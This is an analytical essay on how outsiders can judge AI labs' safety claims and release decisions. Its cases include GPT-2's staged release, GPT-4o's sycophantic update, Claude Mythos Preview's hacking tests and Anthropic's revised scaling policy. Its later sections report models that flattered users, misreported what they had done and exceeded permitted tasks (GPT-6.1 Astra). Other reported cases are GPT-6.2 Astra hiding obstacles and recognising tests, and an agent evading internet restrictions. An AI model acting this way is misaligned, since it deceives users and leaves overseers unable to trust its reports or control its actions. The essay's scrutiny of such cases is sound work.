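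Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up, which would increase the danger. Both reasons may be sincere, but an outsider can't tell how much of the redacted material would help a competitor without reading it.

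She can say that a competent evaluator with unusual access very tentatively believes the 80% figure, but not whether the evidence supports it. METR's readers at least have a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so they know which conclusions they are taking on trust.

A safety claim that outsiders cannot judge is not necessarily poorly supported. The survey with a lowest answer of "<50% chance" was poor support for a claim of very low risk, and METR could say so because it had seen the questions. If a lab refuses to describe a test, outsiders don't know whether the test was poor. If the lab never ran one, its claim has no support from testing, however much it publishes about its procedures. Outsiders should try to find out which of these is true before reaching a verdict. Somebody with interactional expertise in model testing may be able to tell from a system card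 whether a detail is missing or was never relevant.

A verdict of "cannot be judged" doesn't settle whether a lab may release its model. Missing evidence is a reason to wait under a cautious release rule but not under a permissive one, so a lab with a permissive rule could benefit from keeping its tests secret. Critics can make it harder to benefit from secrecy by saying what evidence is missing and who could supply it. At the invented lab, they could ask for the volunteers' scores, the marking rules and a comparison of the two versions. If some of the plans were too dangerous to publish, the lab could show them to a few biologists it hadn't chosen, who could then report whether the marking was fair.

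## What have studies of AI labs shown about safety and release decisions?

Studies of AI labs and the people around them explain fairly well how AI researchers came to treat releasing a model as a safety question. They show much less about whether particular safety claims were true, partly because the people who did the studies seldom tried to find out. Some critics have dismissed the claims anyway, because of the studies' findings about the people who make them.

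### OpenAI and GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text surprisingly well. Given a few lines about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued the story with a fictional biologist exploring the mountains. OpenAI published only a small version of the model because it worried that people would use the full version to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. Other AI researchers found the decision odd, because they normally put their models online for anyone to download.

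In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane treated the decision as an attempt to change how scientists share their work. Between 2019 and 2021 he held 42 interviews with 37 people, including OpenAI staff and researchers elsewhere who had reacted to the decision. He also collected thousands of tweets. Most of the researchers he emailed never replied, and he suspected that those who did were unusually interested in AI risk or publishing.

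Shevlane explains the worry about misuse without judging whether it was well supported, writing, "I do not focus on substantiating these risks." He wanted to know how a worry about risk gets into the rules for sharing research, and those rules can change whether or not the worry is justified.

His account of events inside the lab begins before GPT-2. In 2018, academics at Oxford and Cambridge and staff at OpenAI published a report on the malicious use of AI, in which they asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publishing their findings for security reasons. Soon afterwards, OpenAI adopted a charter in which it said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

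OpenAI staff spent part of 2018 playing with GPT-2. A senior member of the lab, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered asking people whether "deep fakes for text" were something to worry about. Cameron said most were confused, "including us". Some told Cameron not to release the model before the American midterm elections that November.

In its February announcement, OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. In May, it described its policy as a "staged release", in which it would publish larger and larger versions of GPT-2 and watch for misuse of each before publishing the next.

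### What the case shows about motives

The worry behind OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 had already appeared in its charter, which was nearly a year old at the time of the announcement, and in the report, which was older still. This makes it less likely that OpenAI made up the danger to get attention. Cameron's story also includes a good deal of confusion, which someone polishing the lab's reputation would probably have left out.

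This is decent evidence that the worry wasn't invented at the last minute. It can't rule out longer-term self-interest, since a lab that wants to be known as responsible might also write a charter and then look for a chance to act on it. Internal messages from 2018 might help show which explanation is right, but Shevlane didn't have free access to the lab's internal workings, and Cameron was describing events that were already over.

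The release of GPT-3 in 2020 is harder to interpret. OpenAI had become a for-profit company by then, and GPT-3 was its first product. Customers used the model through OpenAI's servers, which let the company charge them, monitor their use and forbid some uses, such as targeted political messaging. Keeping the model private now protected the company's income as well as reducing misuse, so OpenAI would have had a reason to do it even if nobody there had been worried. With GPT-2 it had no product to protect, so its decision to hold the model back is better evidence of what its staff believed.

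### The misuse claim in hindsight

Some claims in OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement had much more support than others. OpenAI said that GPT-2 could write coherent text, and the published samples supported this, although the model often needed several attempts. OpenAI also said that AI researchers would eventually need a way of handling dangerous models. This was a forecast about later models, so it couldn't be tested on GPT-2.

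The claim that people might misuse the full version on a large scale had the least evidence. Samples show what a model can write, but not whether a propagandist would use it or find it more useful than cheap human writers. According to Shevlane, OpenAI's own staff weren't confident about the risks.

Staged release, which was meant to supply the missing evidence, was a weak test. If the small version was too clumsy to be useful to propagandists but the full version would have been very useful to them, OpenAI would have seen no misuse of the small version and learned almost nothing about the full one. Misuse is also hard to trace, because fake text doesn't show which model wrote it. OpenAI would therefore probably have seen little misuse of the small version whether or not the full version was dangerous.

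In November 2019, OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The release doesn't seem to have led to large amounts of fake text. That would count against a confident prediction of widespread misuse, but OpenAI had said only that misuse was possible and that it didn't know how likely it was. The delay may also have given people time to prepare, so we can't be certain what an immediate release would have done. Machine-written text did become common online once much better models arrived, which makes the worry about this kind of misuse look sensible but doesn't show that GPT-2 itself was dangerous.

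Whether OpenAI was right to wait depends on the release rule as well as the misuse claim. Someone with a cautious rule could defend the delay on the evidence available in February, while someone with a permissive rule would have published at once. Waiting also made GPT-2's risks harder to study. Many researchers complained that they were well placed to do this work but couldn't, because OpenAI had restricted their access to limit the model's spread. For those nine months, they had to rely largely on OpenAI's word about the danger.

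### Why other researchers resisted

Staged release could work only if other labs held back too. A few did withhold similar models, but others published theirs. An undergraduate reproduced GPT-2, and one group trained a model of the same kind specifically to write fake news. Shevlane also discusses the free computing power available for replicating OpenAI's work.

Shevlane attributes the resistance to how AI research is organised. Researchers earn credit for work that others can download and build on, and once they have published it, they have no say in how anyone uses it. Shevlane adapts an idea from the sociologist Thomas Gieryn, who thought that scientists separate producing knowledge from using it so that they won't be blamed for the uses. Shevlane argues that in AI the publishing system makes this separation for them, so they can help to build a technology and still regard its effects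 as somebody else's business.

Researchers also protested in 2020, when NeurIPS, the most prestigious conference in the field, began asking authors for a statement on the possible social consequences of their work. The organisers weakened the requirement the following year. Since OpenAI didn't run the conference, the protest favours Shevlane's explanation over the rival one that researchers distrusted OpenAI.

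His explanation is symmetrical, which discussions of GPT-2 often aren't. Both OpenAI's worry and its critics' confidence that openness was best had social causes. A belief that relieves people of responsibility may still be true, so the critics could have been right that sharing GPT-2 would do little harm.

Shevlane describes four views of science and society that conflicted with staged release:

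- Scientists produce knowledge, and society benefits from it.
- Scientists have little power over the effects of a technology, because society determines them.
- Society is a threat to science, so researchers need to manage how the public sees AI.
- Society should take part in deciding who gets access to research.

Evidence can help test the claim that scientists are powerless. If rivals can reproduce a model within months, one lab's restraint delays its spread by only months, and the replications of GPT-2 suggest that OpenAI's restraint had roughly this effect. But a delay of a few months might still be useful if somebody uses it to build defences. The demand that society should have a say is a different objection, because it would apply even if OpenAI had judged the risk perfectly. OpenAI had made a decision on everyone's behalf, and evidence about misuse could not show that it was entitled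 to.

Shevlane calls staged release "partially successful", since a few other groups copied it. It slowed the spread of such models, but that benefited the public only if their spread was dangerous, which he chose not to examine. Readers could easily mistake his explanation for a judgement that staged release was good for the public.

### The AI safety community

Many of the people who worry about dangerous models belong to what Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton call an epistemic community, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge (*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, 2024). Its founding ideas come from effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good; longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future; and the study of threats to humanity's survival.

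Ahmed told Justin Hendrix in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that the project began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to the field. She said some computer science professors accepted money from his fund to take time off teaching and thought of it as just another grant. His company went bankrupt that year, but the community kept growing.

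The study describes four ways in which the community sustains itself and gains influence:

- Web forums and career advice bring in new members and help them to find jobs in the field.
- Forecasting gives the community estimates of when powerful AI might arrive and what it might do.
- Research papers turn its concerns into technical problems, such as how to make a system behave as people intend.
- Prize competitions pay people to work on those problems.

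According to Navaie's summary of the findings, members rely heavily on trust and reputation, and their close network gives a fairly small group a great deal of influence over policy. It also creates a risk of monoculture, in which nobody notices a mistake that everyone shares. On *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that people post research on the forums without peer review, and that others quickly build on it because the subject seems so urgent. She also told Hendrix that she had seen forum users advise one another to play down a project's links to effective altruism. That is a more serious complaint than closeness, because outsiders can't take into account an allegiance they don't know about.

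The study's findings partly depend on how it defines membership of the AI safety community. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) quotes Ahmed and colleagues as saying that people in AI safety are generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". Others define the field more broadly, to include ordinary accidents and misuse. A researcher who looks for a community where people worry about catastrophe will find that its members share that worry, but she can't assume that the lawyers, security engineers and product managers at a frontier lab do too.

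People in the field seem to disagree with one another more than the word "monoculture" suggests. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, found more disagreement with the field's standard views than its author had expected. Ahmed herself kept meeting people in effective altruism T-shirts and the like who told her they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the community.

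Others accept the charge of insularity. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual world, researchers escaped some of academia's faults and perhaps lost some of its strengths. One reader, replying to the article and not to Ahmed's study, called this "spot-on" and thought that researchers who talk mostly to each other had never learned to explain themselves to anyone else. The reply does not show whether the researchers are right.

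### Does a close-knit culture make its claims less credible?

According to the study's abstract, which Princeton CITP reproduces, understanding the community's culture is "crucial to evaluating these claims". This is true of one sort of evidence, the agreement of many members.

Suppose 20 people estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, and we average their answers. The average is much more reliable than any one answer if their errors are independent, but if they have all read the same three books and the same forum, their errors will tend to go in the same direction. For *n* people whose errors have the same spread and a correlation of *r*, the average is as reliable as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people. With 20 people and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.9 independent people, and adding 30 more members of the same community would raise it only to about 2.

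If a sociologist shows that people in AI safety learned their views from one another, their agreement is weaker evidence for those views than it looks. It doesn't follow that they are wrong, or even that their arguments are weak.

Worry about catastrophe also extends beyond the community. In a 2022 survey that Shevlane cites, 36% of the AI researchers who responded thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war. They may have picked up the idea from the community, though, in which case their errors would also be correlated with those of its members.

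Some of the critics have also reviewed one another's work. Ahmed's study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, and one of the editors told Hendrix that the contributors had peer-reviewed each other's papers. Her co-editor described the process as "supportive". Earlier reviewers elsewhere had complained that some of the papers were too negative, and the editors wanted to push back against that pressure. They may have been right to, but readers should discount agreement among like-minded critics who review one another's work, much as they should for like-minded forecasters who do the same.

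The study explains the community's beliefs, but in interviews Ahmed also judges them. She told Hendrix that policymakers shouldn't give in to the "manufactured urgency of AI safety", and that instructions for making biological weapons had been online since the internet began. Her point about the instructions is reasonable, but reading forums couldn't establish that AI models add nothing to what is already online. In the invented lab's trial, which was designed to find that out, volunteers with the model scored 1.6 times as high as those with only the internet. If they had scored no better, Ahmed's argument would have had good support in the case of that model.

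ANU RegNet's *AI governance and epistemic community theory* describes a talk on how the idea of an epistemic community might serve the opposite purpose, by helping policymakers decide when to defer to experts on AI risk. The speaker starts from the argument that, because so much is at stake, we should assume that researchers who fear superintelligent AI are broadly correct. This errs in the other direction, because high stakes can justify precautions but aren't evidence that the researchers are right.

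### Lessons from disasters

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) compare AI development with the organisations behind disasters such as Chernobyl and Challenger. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common measure of a model's performance. They think AI developers rely too much on measurements of the model and too little on how people build and use it. They draw six lessons that they say the industry hasn't learned.

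| Warning sign | An earlier case | How Kroll and colleagues see it in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poor perception of risk | NASA lost sight of Challenger's safe temperature range, although a few engineers gave repeated warnings | Developers treat good benchmark scores as safety |
| Bad incentives | Boeing suppressed safety work on the 737 MAX | Companies reward releases, and safety reviewers have no veto |
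| Permanent rush | The US Navy cut safety work on the submarine *Scorpion*, which later sank | Companies talk of a race and ship unfinished products |
| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank changed its risk model after a worrying result | Managers sideline research on harms |
| Safe parts mistaken for a safe system | Chernobyl's operators said they had followed procedure | Developers rely on filters and on tests of single models |
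| Passing on the blame | Air France 447's pilots took the blame for a crash that also involved their autopilot | Companies expect users to catch the errors |

Silicon Valley Bank is a real counterpart to the invented lab that raised its threshold after a bad result. After a stress test showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank badly, its risk staff changed a core assumption in the model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and its customers rushed to withdraw their money.

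This method's weakness is that it starts from disasters. Kroll and colleagues say that the preconditions of disaster exist widely in information technology. If so, most companies with these preconditions haven't had a disaster, and we learn little about a lab's risk by finding them there. Suppose 1% of organisations have a disaster, and 90% of those were in a permanent rush, but so were 80% of the rest. Learning that an organisation is in a permanent rush should then raise our estimate of its risk only from 1% to about 1.1%. To learn more, a researcher would have to compare organisations that failed with similar ones that didn't.

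Their lesson about safe parts is easier to apply because it concerns what a test can measure. The invented lab tested its model in isolation. Customers would use the model with a search engine, other software and one another's advice, so even a perfect test of the model alone would leave part of the risk unmeasured. An outsider can point this out without knowing anything about the lab's culture.

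Developers now write a great deal about their data, models and tests. Kroll and colleagues also question whether this documentation makes systems safer, and say the matter still needs empirical study. Documents help when people use them to work through a decision, but those written afterwards just to meet a requirement can become what the accounting scholar Michael Power called "expensive but meaningless rituals".

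This limits what anyone can learn by reading system cards. Samadi judged how well labs present the support for their claims, which helps readers decide what to believe. But a well-reasoned card could have had no influence on the release. To find out, a researcher would need to know whether the lab wrote the card before or after settling the launch date, and whether a bad result in a draft had ever delayed a launch.

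Large technology companies sometimes delay a launch because of a measurement. Kroll and colleagues describe how engineers who keep online services running agree in advance with managers on how much failure to tolerate. If a service exceeds that limit, the company delays new features. Managers can overrule the engineers, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review. The arrangement works partly because an unreliable service loses money. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, Kroll and colleagues think that pressure has to come from outside, for example from regulation.

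They go too far when they turn to catastrophic risk. They cite Ahmed and colleagues' finding that the AI safety community has settled on a narrow set of technical solutions and ignores work from other disciplines. On that basis they reject questions of risk "from AI" itself or from hypothetical future inventions. But a community's narrowness can't show that the danger it worries about is unreal. Their better reason is that risk arises when the parts of a particular system interact. But interactions between an AI model, its users and a company in a hurry could also produce a catastrophe, so this is a reason to study catastrophic risk through such interactions, not to ignore it.

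Kroll and colleagues' own advice also counts against their position. They blame disasters partly on people's limited imagination about what could go wrong, and recommend that teams imagine a project has already failed and work out why. Much of the AI safety community's work is an exercise of this kind. Kroll and colleagues could fairly reply that they mean real projects, not inventions that don't exist yet, but the distinction becomes harder to draw as labs build systems that people recently considered hypothetical.

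### What the researchers couldn't see

None of these researchers watched a lab decide whether to release a model. They relied on the evidence available to them, which affects what they can conclude.

| Study | Main material | Does it explain a claim or judge its support? | What the material can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane | Interviews, tweets and public documents | Explains | What OpenAI staff told each other before the release |
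| Ahmed and colleagues | Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes | Explains, though Ahmed slides into judging in interviews | Whether the community's ideas changed any particular release |
| Kroll and colleagues | Published accounts of disasters | Judges how developers argue for safety, but slides when it dismisses risk from AI itself | How often organisations with the same faults avoid disaster |
| Samadi | Eight release documents | Judges how well the documents present their support | What the labs left out, and whether the documents affected the decisions |

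Public material has its own biases. Someone who reads forums learns most about the people who post, who may be more certain than those who only read. Shevlane followed researchers on Twitter, so he would have heard less from those who preferred to get on with their work, which is the reason a few gave him for declining an interview.

Interviews with insiders can go further, but only some insiders agree to talk. The presenters of Overthink describe a report commissioned by the US State Department and based on conversations with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Many had concerns about safety, and the presenters took this as a sign that the public should pay attention. These interviews are a good reason to look into the concerns, but a poor guide to how many employees share them. Suppose that 100 of a lab's 1,000 staff are worried, and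 that half of the worried staff agree to an interview but only 5% of the others do. The interviewer will meet 50 worried people and 45 who aren't, and may conclude that most of the lab's staff are worried, although only 10% are.

Former employees can speak more freely than current ones, but they are also an unusual group, especially if they left over a disagreement. How much this matters depends on what they are testifying about. Kroll and colleagues cite Frances Haugen, who said publicly after leaving Meta that its researchers had found Instagram harmed teenage girls' mental health and that the company had systematically ignored the findings. The company's research records could confirm what the researchers found. It is harder to establish from one person's account whether managers ignored the findings or read them and disagreed, so an investigator would also want to hear from someone who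 was present for those discussions and stayed at the company.

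## What does this approach conclude about recent release decisions?

Public evidence is enough to judge the main claim in two of four recent decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI was wrong that an update had improved GPT-4o's personality. Anthropic was right that Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking, at least against weakly defended networks, even though the company had an obvious reason to exaggerate. Outsiders can't yet tell whether Anthropic had a sound argument for dropping its pledge to pause, or how badly GPT-6.1 Astra did in OpenAI's tests. But they can sometimes judge a decision without being able to judge the claim behind it.

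### GPT-4o and the users who liked it

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Friday 25 April 2025. It began withdrawing the update the following Monday because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and made no formal safety claim about it. But Sam Altman wrote on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality", and the launch implied that the update had passed the usual checks.

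OpenAI described those checks a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Tests on prepared questions had generally gone well. So had an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company looks at their ratings and how much they use it. But some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said it felt "slightly off". OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users. It decided to go with the users' ratings, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

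The A/B test was a poor guide because people tend to like flattery, so a flattering update would probably have done at least as well as an honest one. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and it thinks this helped to cause the problem. It was therefore judging the update partly by the same kind of feedback used to train it. The testers' unease was the best evidence available, since they would have been less likely to feel it if the model had been behaving normally. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) likewise thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the measurements over the testers.

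OpenAI mentions no outside check before the launch, but users provided one within hours. When somebody asked, as a joke, about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that Anthropic had developed a proper test in 2022, so testing would have been feasible. The article draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times.

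One explanation for the launch is that OpenAI wanted more people to use ChatGPT. Four employees told the reporters that users of the winning version, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back every day, and the rate at which users returned had become an important measure at the company. Another explanation is that managers trusted their measurements. The two are hard to separate. A spokesperson said OpenAI tracks whether people return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful to them, and someone who believes that will see growth as evidence of a good product.

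Later events fit the growth explanation fairly well. OpenAI replaced HH with a version from March, called GG, to keep its gains in maths, science and coding, although Altman's complaint about sycophancy also covered GG. In October, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo with the goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. But an investigator should also look for decisions that went the other way. In August, OpenAI had made the less validating GPT-5 its default model, and some users complained that it was cold.

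The two accounts also differ about the testers' warning. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem. Both statements could be true if the team never raised it in the formal review. The dates of the Slack messages would help settle this.

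OpenAI's claim about personality failed by the company's own standard, since its published rules for model behaviour discourage sycophancy. The decision was also a mistake given what the company knew at the time. It could have left the existing version in place for a few weeks while it investigated what felt off, with little harm to anyone. The best defence is that testers may grumble about every update, so a company that always listened would never launch anything. OpenAI hasn't published how often it had overruled testers before, or how often they had been right.

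Nobody knows how much harm the update did, either. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. HH was online for only a few days, so the decision to restore GG may have mattered more. We also can't tell from these cases how many of the crises ChatGPT caused, because some of its hundreds of millions of users would have had a crisis anyway.

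### Mythos Preview and the charge of hype

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company claimed the model was too powerful for general release, as Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Only selected organisations could use it, through a scheme called Project Glasswing, according to daily.dev's *Claude Mythos Preview completes full cyberattack simulation for the first time*.

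Some people suspected hype, because a model too dangerous to sell is good publicity for a company's other models. In *Mythos or mirage*, Jowers (2026) told security specialists to look "past the marketing" to the burdens such a model would bring. He was writing for Airbus Protect, which itself sells security services.

Readers didn't have to rely on either company, because Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had early access to the model and had been testing AI hacking skills since 2023. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment what really happened and why it matters* points out that AISI's job was to find out what the model could do, not to judge Anthropic's motives.

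AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The harder test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from looking around to taking complete control, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

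Three complete attacks in ten attempts are strong evidence that the model could do this. If it had an independent 50% chance of passing each step, it would have finished about once in four billion attempts. But ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 65%.

In May, AISI reported that a newer version had finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time, so these figures are weak evidence of improvement. The newer version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which is more convincing because no model had completed it before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, so a competitor's model had matched the original result about a month after the announcement.

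The simulations were easier than many real attacks. AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. The network had no defenders or defensive tools, and the model wasn't penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. But the tests may also understate the model's abilities, because its performance was still improving when it reached AISI's computing limit.

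Anthropic may have restricted the model because it was worried, because exclusivity attracts attention, or because it wanted to start with large customers. The restriction is consistent with all three motives, so an investigator could learn more from which organisations got access, what they paid, and whether Anthropic turned away any that would have paid well but had poor security. Anthropic let AISI, a government body, check its claim about the model. This is some evidence that Anthropic believed the claim, since AISI could easily have found the model unremarkable, but the company may also have enjoyed the publicity.

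Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking therefore holds, whatever the company's motive for making it. AISI's results don't show whether the model was dangerous to well-defended systems. The claim that it was "too powerful for general release" is partly a value judgement, so no simulation could establish it.

The decision to limit access was reasonable. Many networks are weakly defended, so even someone with a permissive release rule had grounds for some restriction. But the restriction denied organisations outside the scheme a tool that might have helped them find their own weaknesses, and Anthropic decided which organisations to exclude. The benefit of limiting access also shrinks once other companies' models have the same capabilities.

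Developers can also be cautious without limiting access to the whole model. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking but released it widely in November, with tighter limits on high-risk requests. It isn't known how Anthropic weighed such alternatives for Mythos Preview.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

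Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company not to train or deploy models unless it had adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

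Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the argument from competition. If one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development and the careful developer can no longer do useful safety research, which could leave the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation hadn't arisen yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

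The argument is coherent, but it depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose competitors' models carry a 4% risk of catastrophe and Anthropic's would add one percentage point. Carrying on makes the world safer only if Anthropic's research, example and lobbying reduce the competitors' risk by more than one point, a quarter of the total they pose. Anthropic gives no estimate of this in the policy. Every company can use the same reasoning. If five companies each add one point and treat the other four points as unavoidable, each can say it makes little difference, while the total is 5%. Anthropic partly recognises this problem. It promises to say when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, and it requires its board and its oversight trust to approve decisions that rely heavily on this kind of comparison.

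OpenAI has since shown that a leading company can stop training for several weeks and remain a leading company. It paused training of its most capable models in September and had resumed by mid-November, after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). By then it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. But this is weak evidence about a year-long pause, which is closer to what Anthropic was worried about.

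Anyone can compare the old and new policies to see how the standard changed. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe the old policy as listing the measures needed to keep risk acceptable at each level of capability. Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It still promises to delay if it has a "highly capable" model, or will have one very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In that case, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If its competitors have all shown strong safety measures, it will also delay if necessary to match them.

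The promise binds Anthropic only when it has clear evidence that nobody is about to catch up, which it would rarely have in a close race. The company also decides for itself when it has lost its lead. In return, outsiders get more information, because Anthropic will publish a risk report every three to six months and must obtain an outside review if a report on a highly capable model is significantly redacted.

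Claims that Anthropic's models are safe belong in the risk reports, where readers can examine them. Neither the argument from competition nor the new standard is such a claim. It is a mistake for critics to take the rewrite as proof that the models have become more dangerous, or for supporters to take the argument from competition as proof that continuing is safe. If every lab is racing, that may explain why a risky model is worth building, but it doesn't make the model less risky.

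Either commercial pressure or a sincere belief in the argument could explain the rewrite. Anthropic openly gave competition as its reason, so the disagreement is about whether it was acting for the world's benefit or to keep its customers. The timing fits both explanations. In the same month, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research, using evidence that METR found inadequate. A company that expected to reach a threshold soon would have had a commercial reason to loosen its rules first, but a company sincerely preparing for a race would also have acted before reaching it.

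Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider any lab's safety commitments worthless. Anthropic can reply that it always described the policy as a living document. Both have a point. Anthropic didn't secretly violate the pledge, but a pledge is of little use if the company can withdraw it before it becomes hard to keep.

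We cannot yet judge the argument from competition, so we cannot say whether Anthropic was right to act on it. The new promise to pause is still much weaker than the old one, and if the company no longer intended to keep the old promise, it was better to say so than to let people rely on it. Anthropic has revised the policy three more times, most recently on 26 May. The public does not know what the company's leaders thought it would lose by pausing, or whether they expected to have to pause soon.

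### GPT-6.1 Astra and the revenue OpenAI gave up

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In some tests, the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

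OpenAI was therefore claiming that its own product was not good enough. It described the tests to reporters but apparently gave no figures, and it doesn't seem to have published a system card for the model. No independent results seem to be public either. Some coverage makes the evidence look stronger than it is by mentioning other models. AISI's finding about simulated attacks on unauthorised targets concerned the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, and the agent that got around its internet restrictions on 20 September was a third model, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* makes clear.

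A company that gives up revenue for safety seems to show that its concern is sincere. How strong this evidence is depends on what a company with no interest in safety would have done. Suppose a lab sincerely worried about a model would shelve it 60% of the time, and a lab that cared only about its reputation would do so 10% of the time. A reader who initially thought both kinds of lab equally likely should, after seeing the model shelved, raise the probability of sincerity from 50% to about 86%.

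But OpenAI's reputation was at unusual risk that week. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. A lab that cared only about its reputation might well have shelved the model 45% of the time in these conditions. The probability that OpenAI was sincere would then rise only from 0.50 to 0.57.

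OpenAI also gave up fairly little by shelving the model. It still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, planned to train the shelved model further, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

Jain said the developers had made the model less "lazy" about difficult tasks, and that there was a trade-off between persistence and staying within bounds. Few businesses want an assistant that acts without permission and then misreports what it did, so OpenAI may also have had a plainer commercial reason for its decision. If so, its interests coincided with its users' safety, and the decision can't show which mattered more to the company.

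Later releases help test whether OpenAI applied the standard it described. In October, it released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model from the same series. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI said Terra was more likely than its predecessor to stay within scope and to be honest about obstacles. We would expect this if the standard was genuine.

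The release of GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to judge. According to the passages of OpenAI's system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September partly because of how it reported its work. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse in this respect, and GPT-6.2 Astra only slightly worse than the model already on sale, or OpenAI may have lowered its standard. Outsiders can't tell which without the figures for GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the problem, and Infobae reports that the company is investigating the cause.

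GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. This makes its good results on the other alignment tests less informative, since a model that behaves well only when observed would also do well on them. Irregular, an outside firm, tested the model's hacking abilities, but those tests don't check whether the model's reports are honest.

OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.1 Astra misled its users is believable, because companies seldom say this about their own flagship unless it's true. But outsiders are taking the claim on trust and can't say how serious the problem was. The decision to shelve the model is easier to judge. Customers could keep using the older model, so waiting did them little harm, while releasing a model that conceals what it has done might have harmed them a lot. Shelving it was therefore reasonable, whether OpenAI was worried about its users, the Senate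 or its sales.

### Where the verdicts differ

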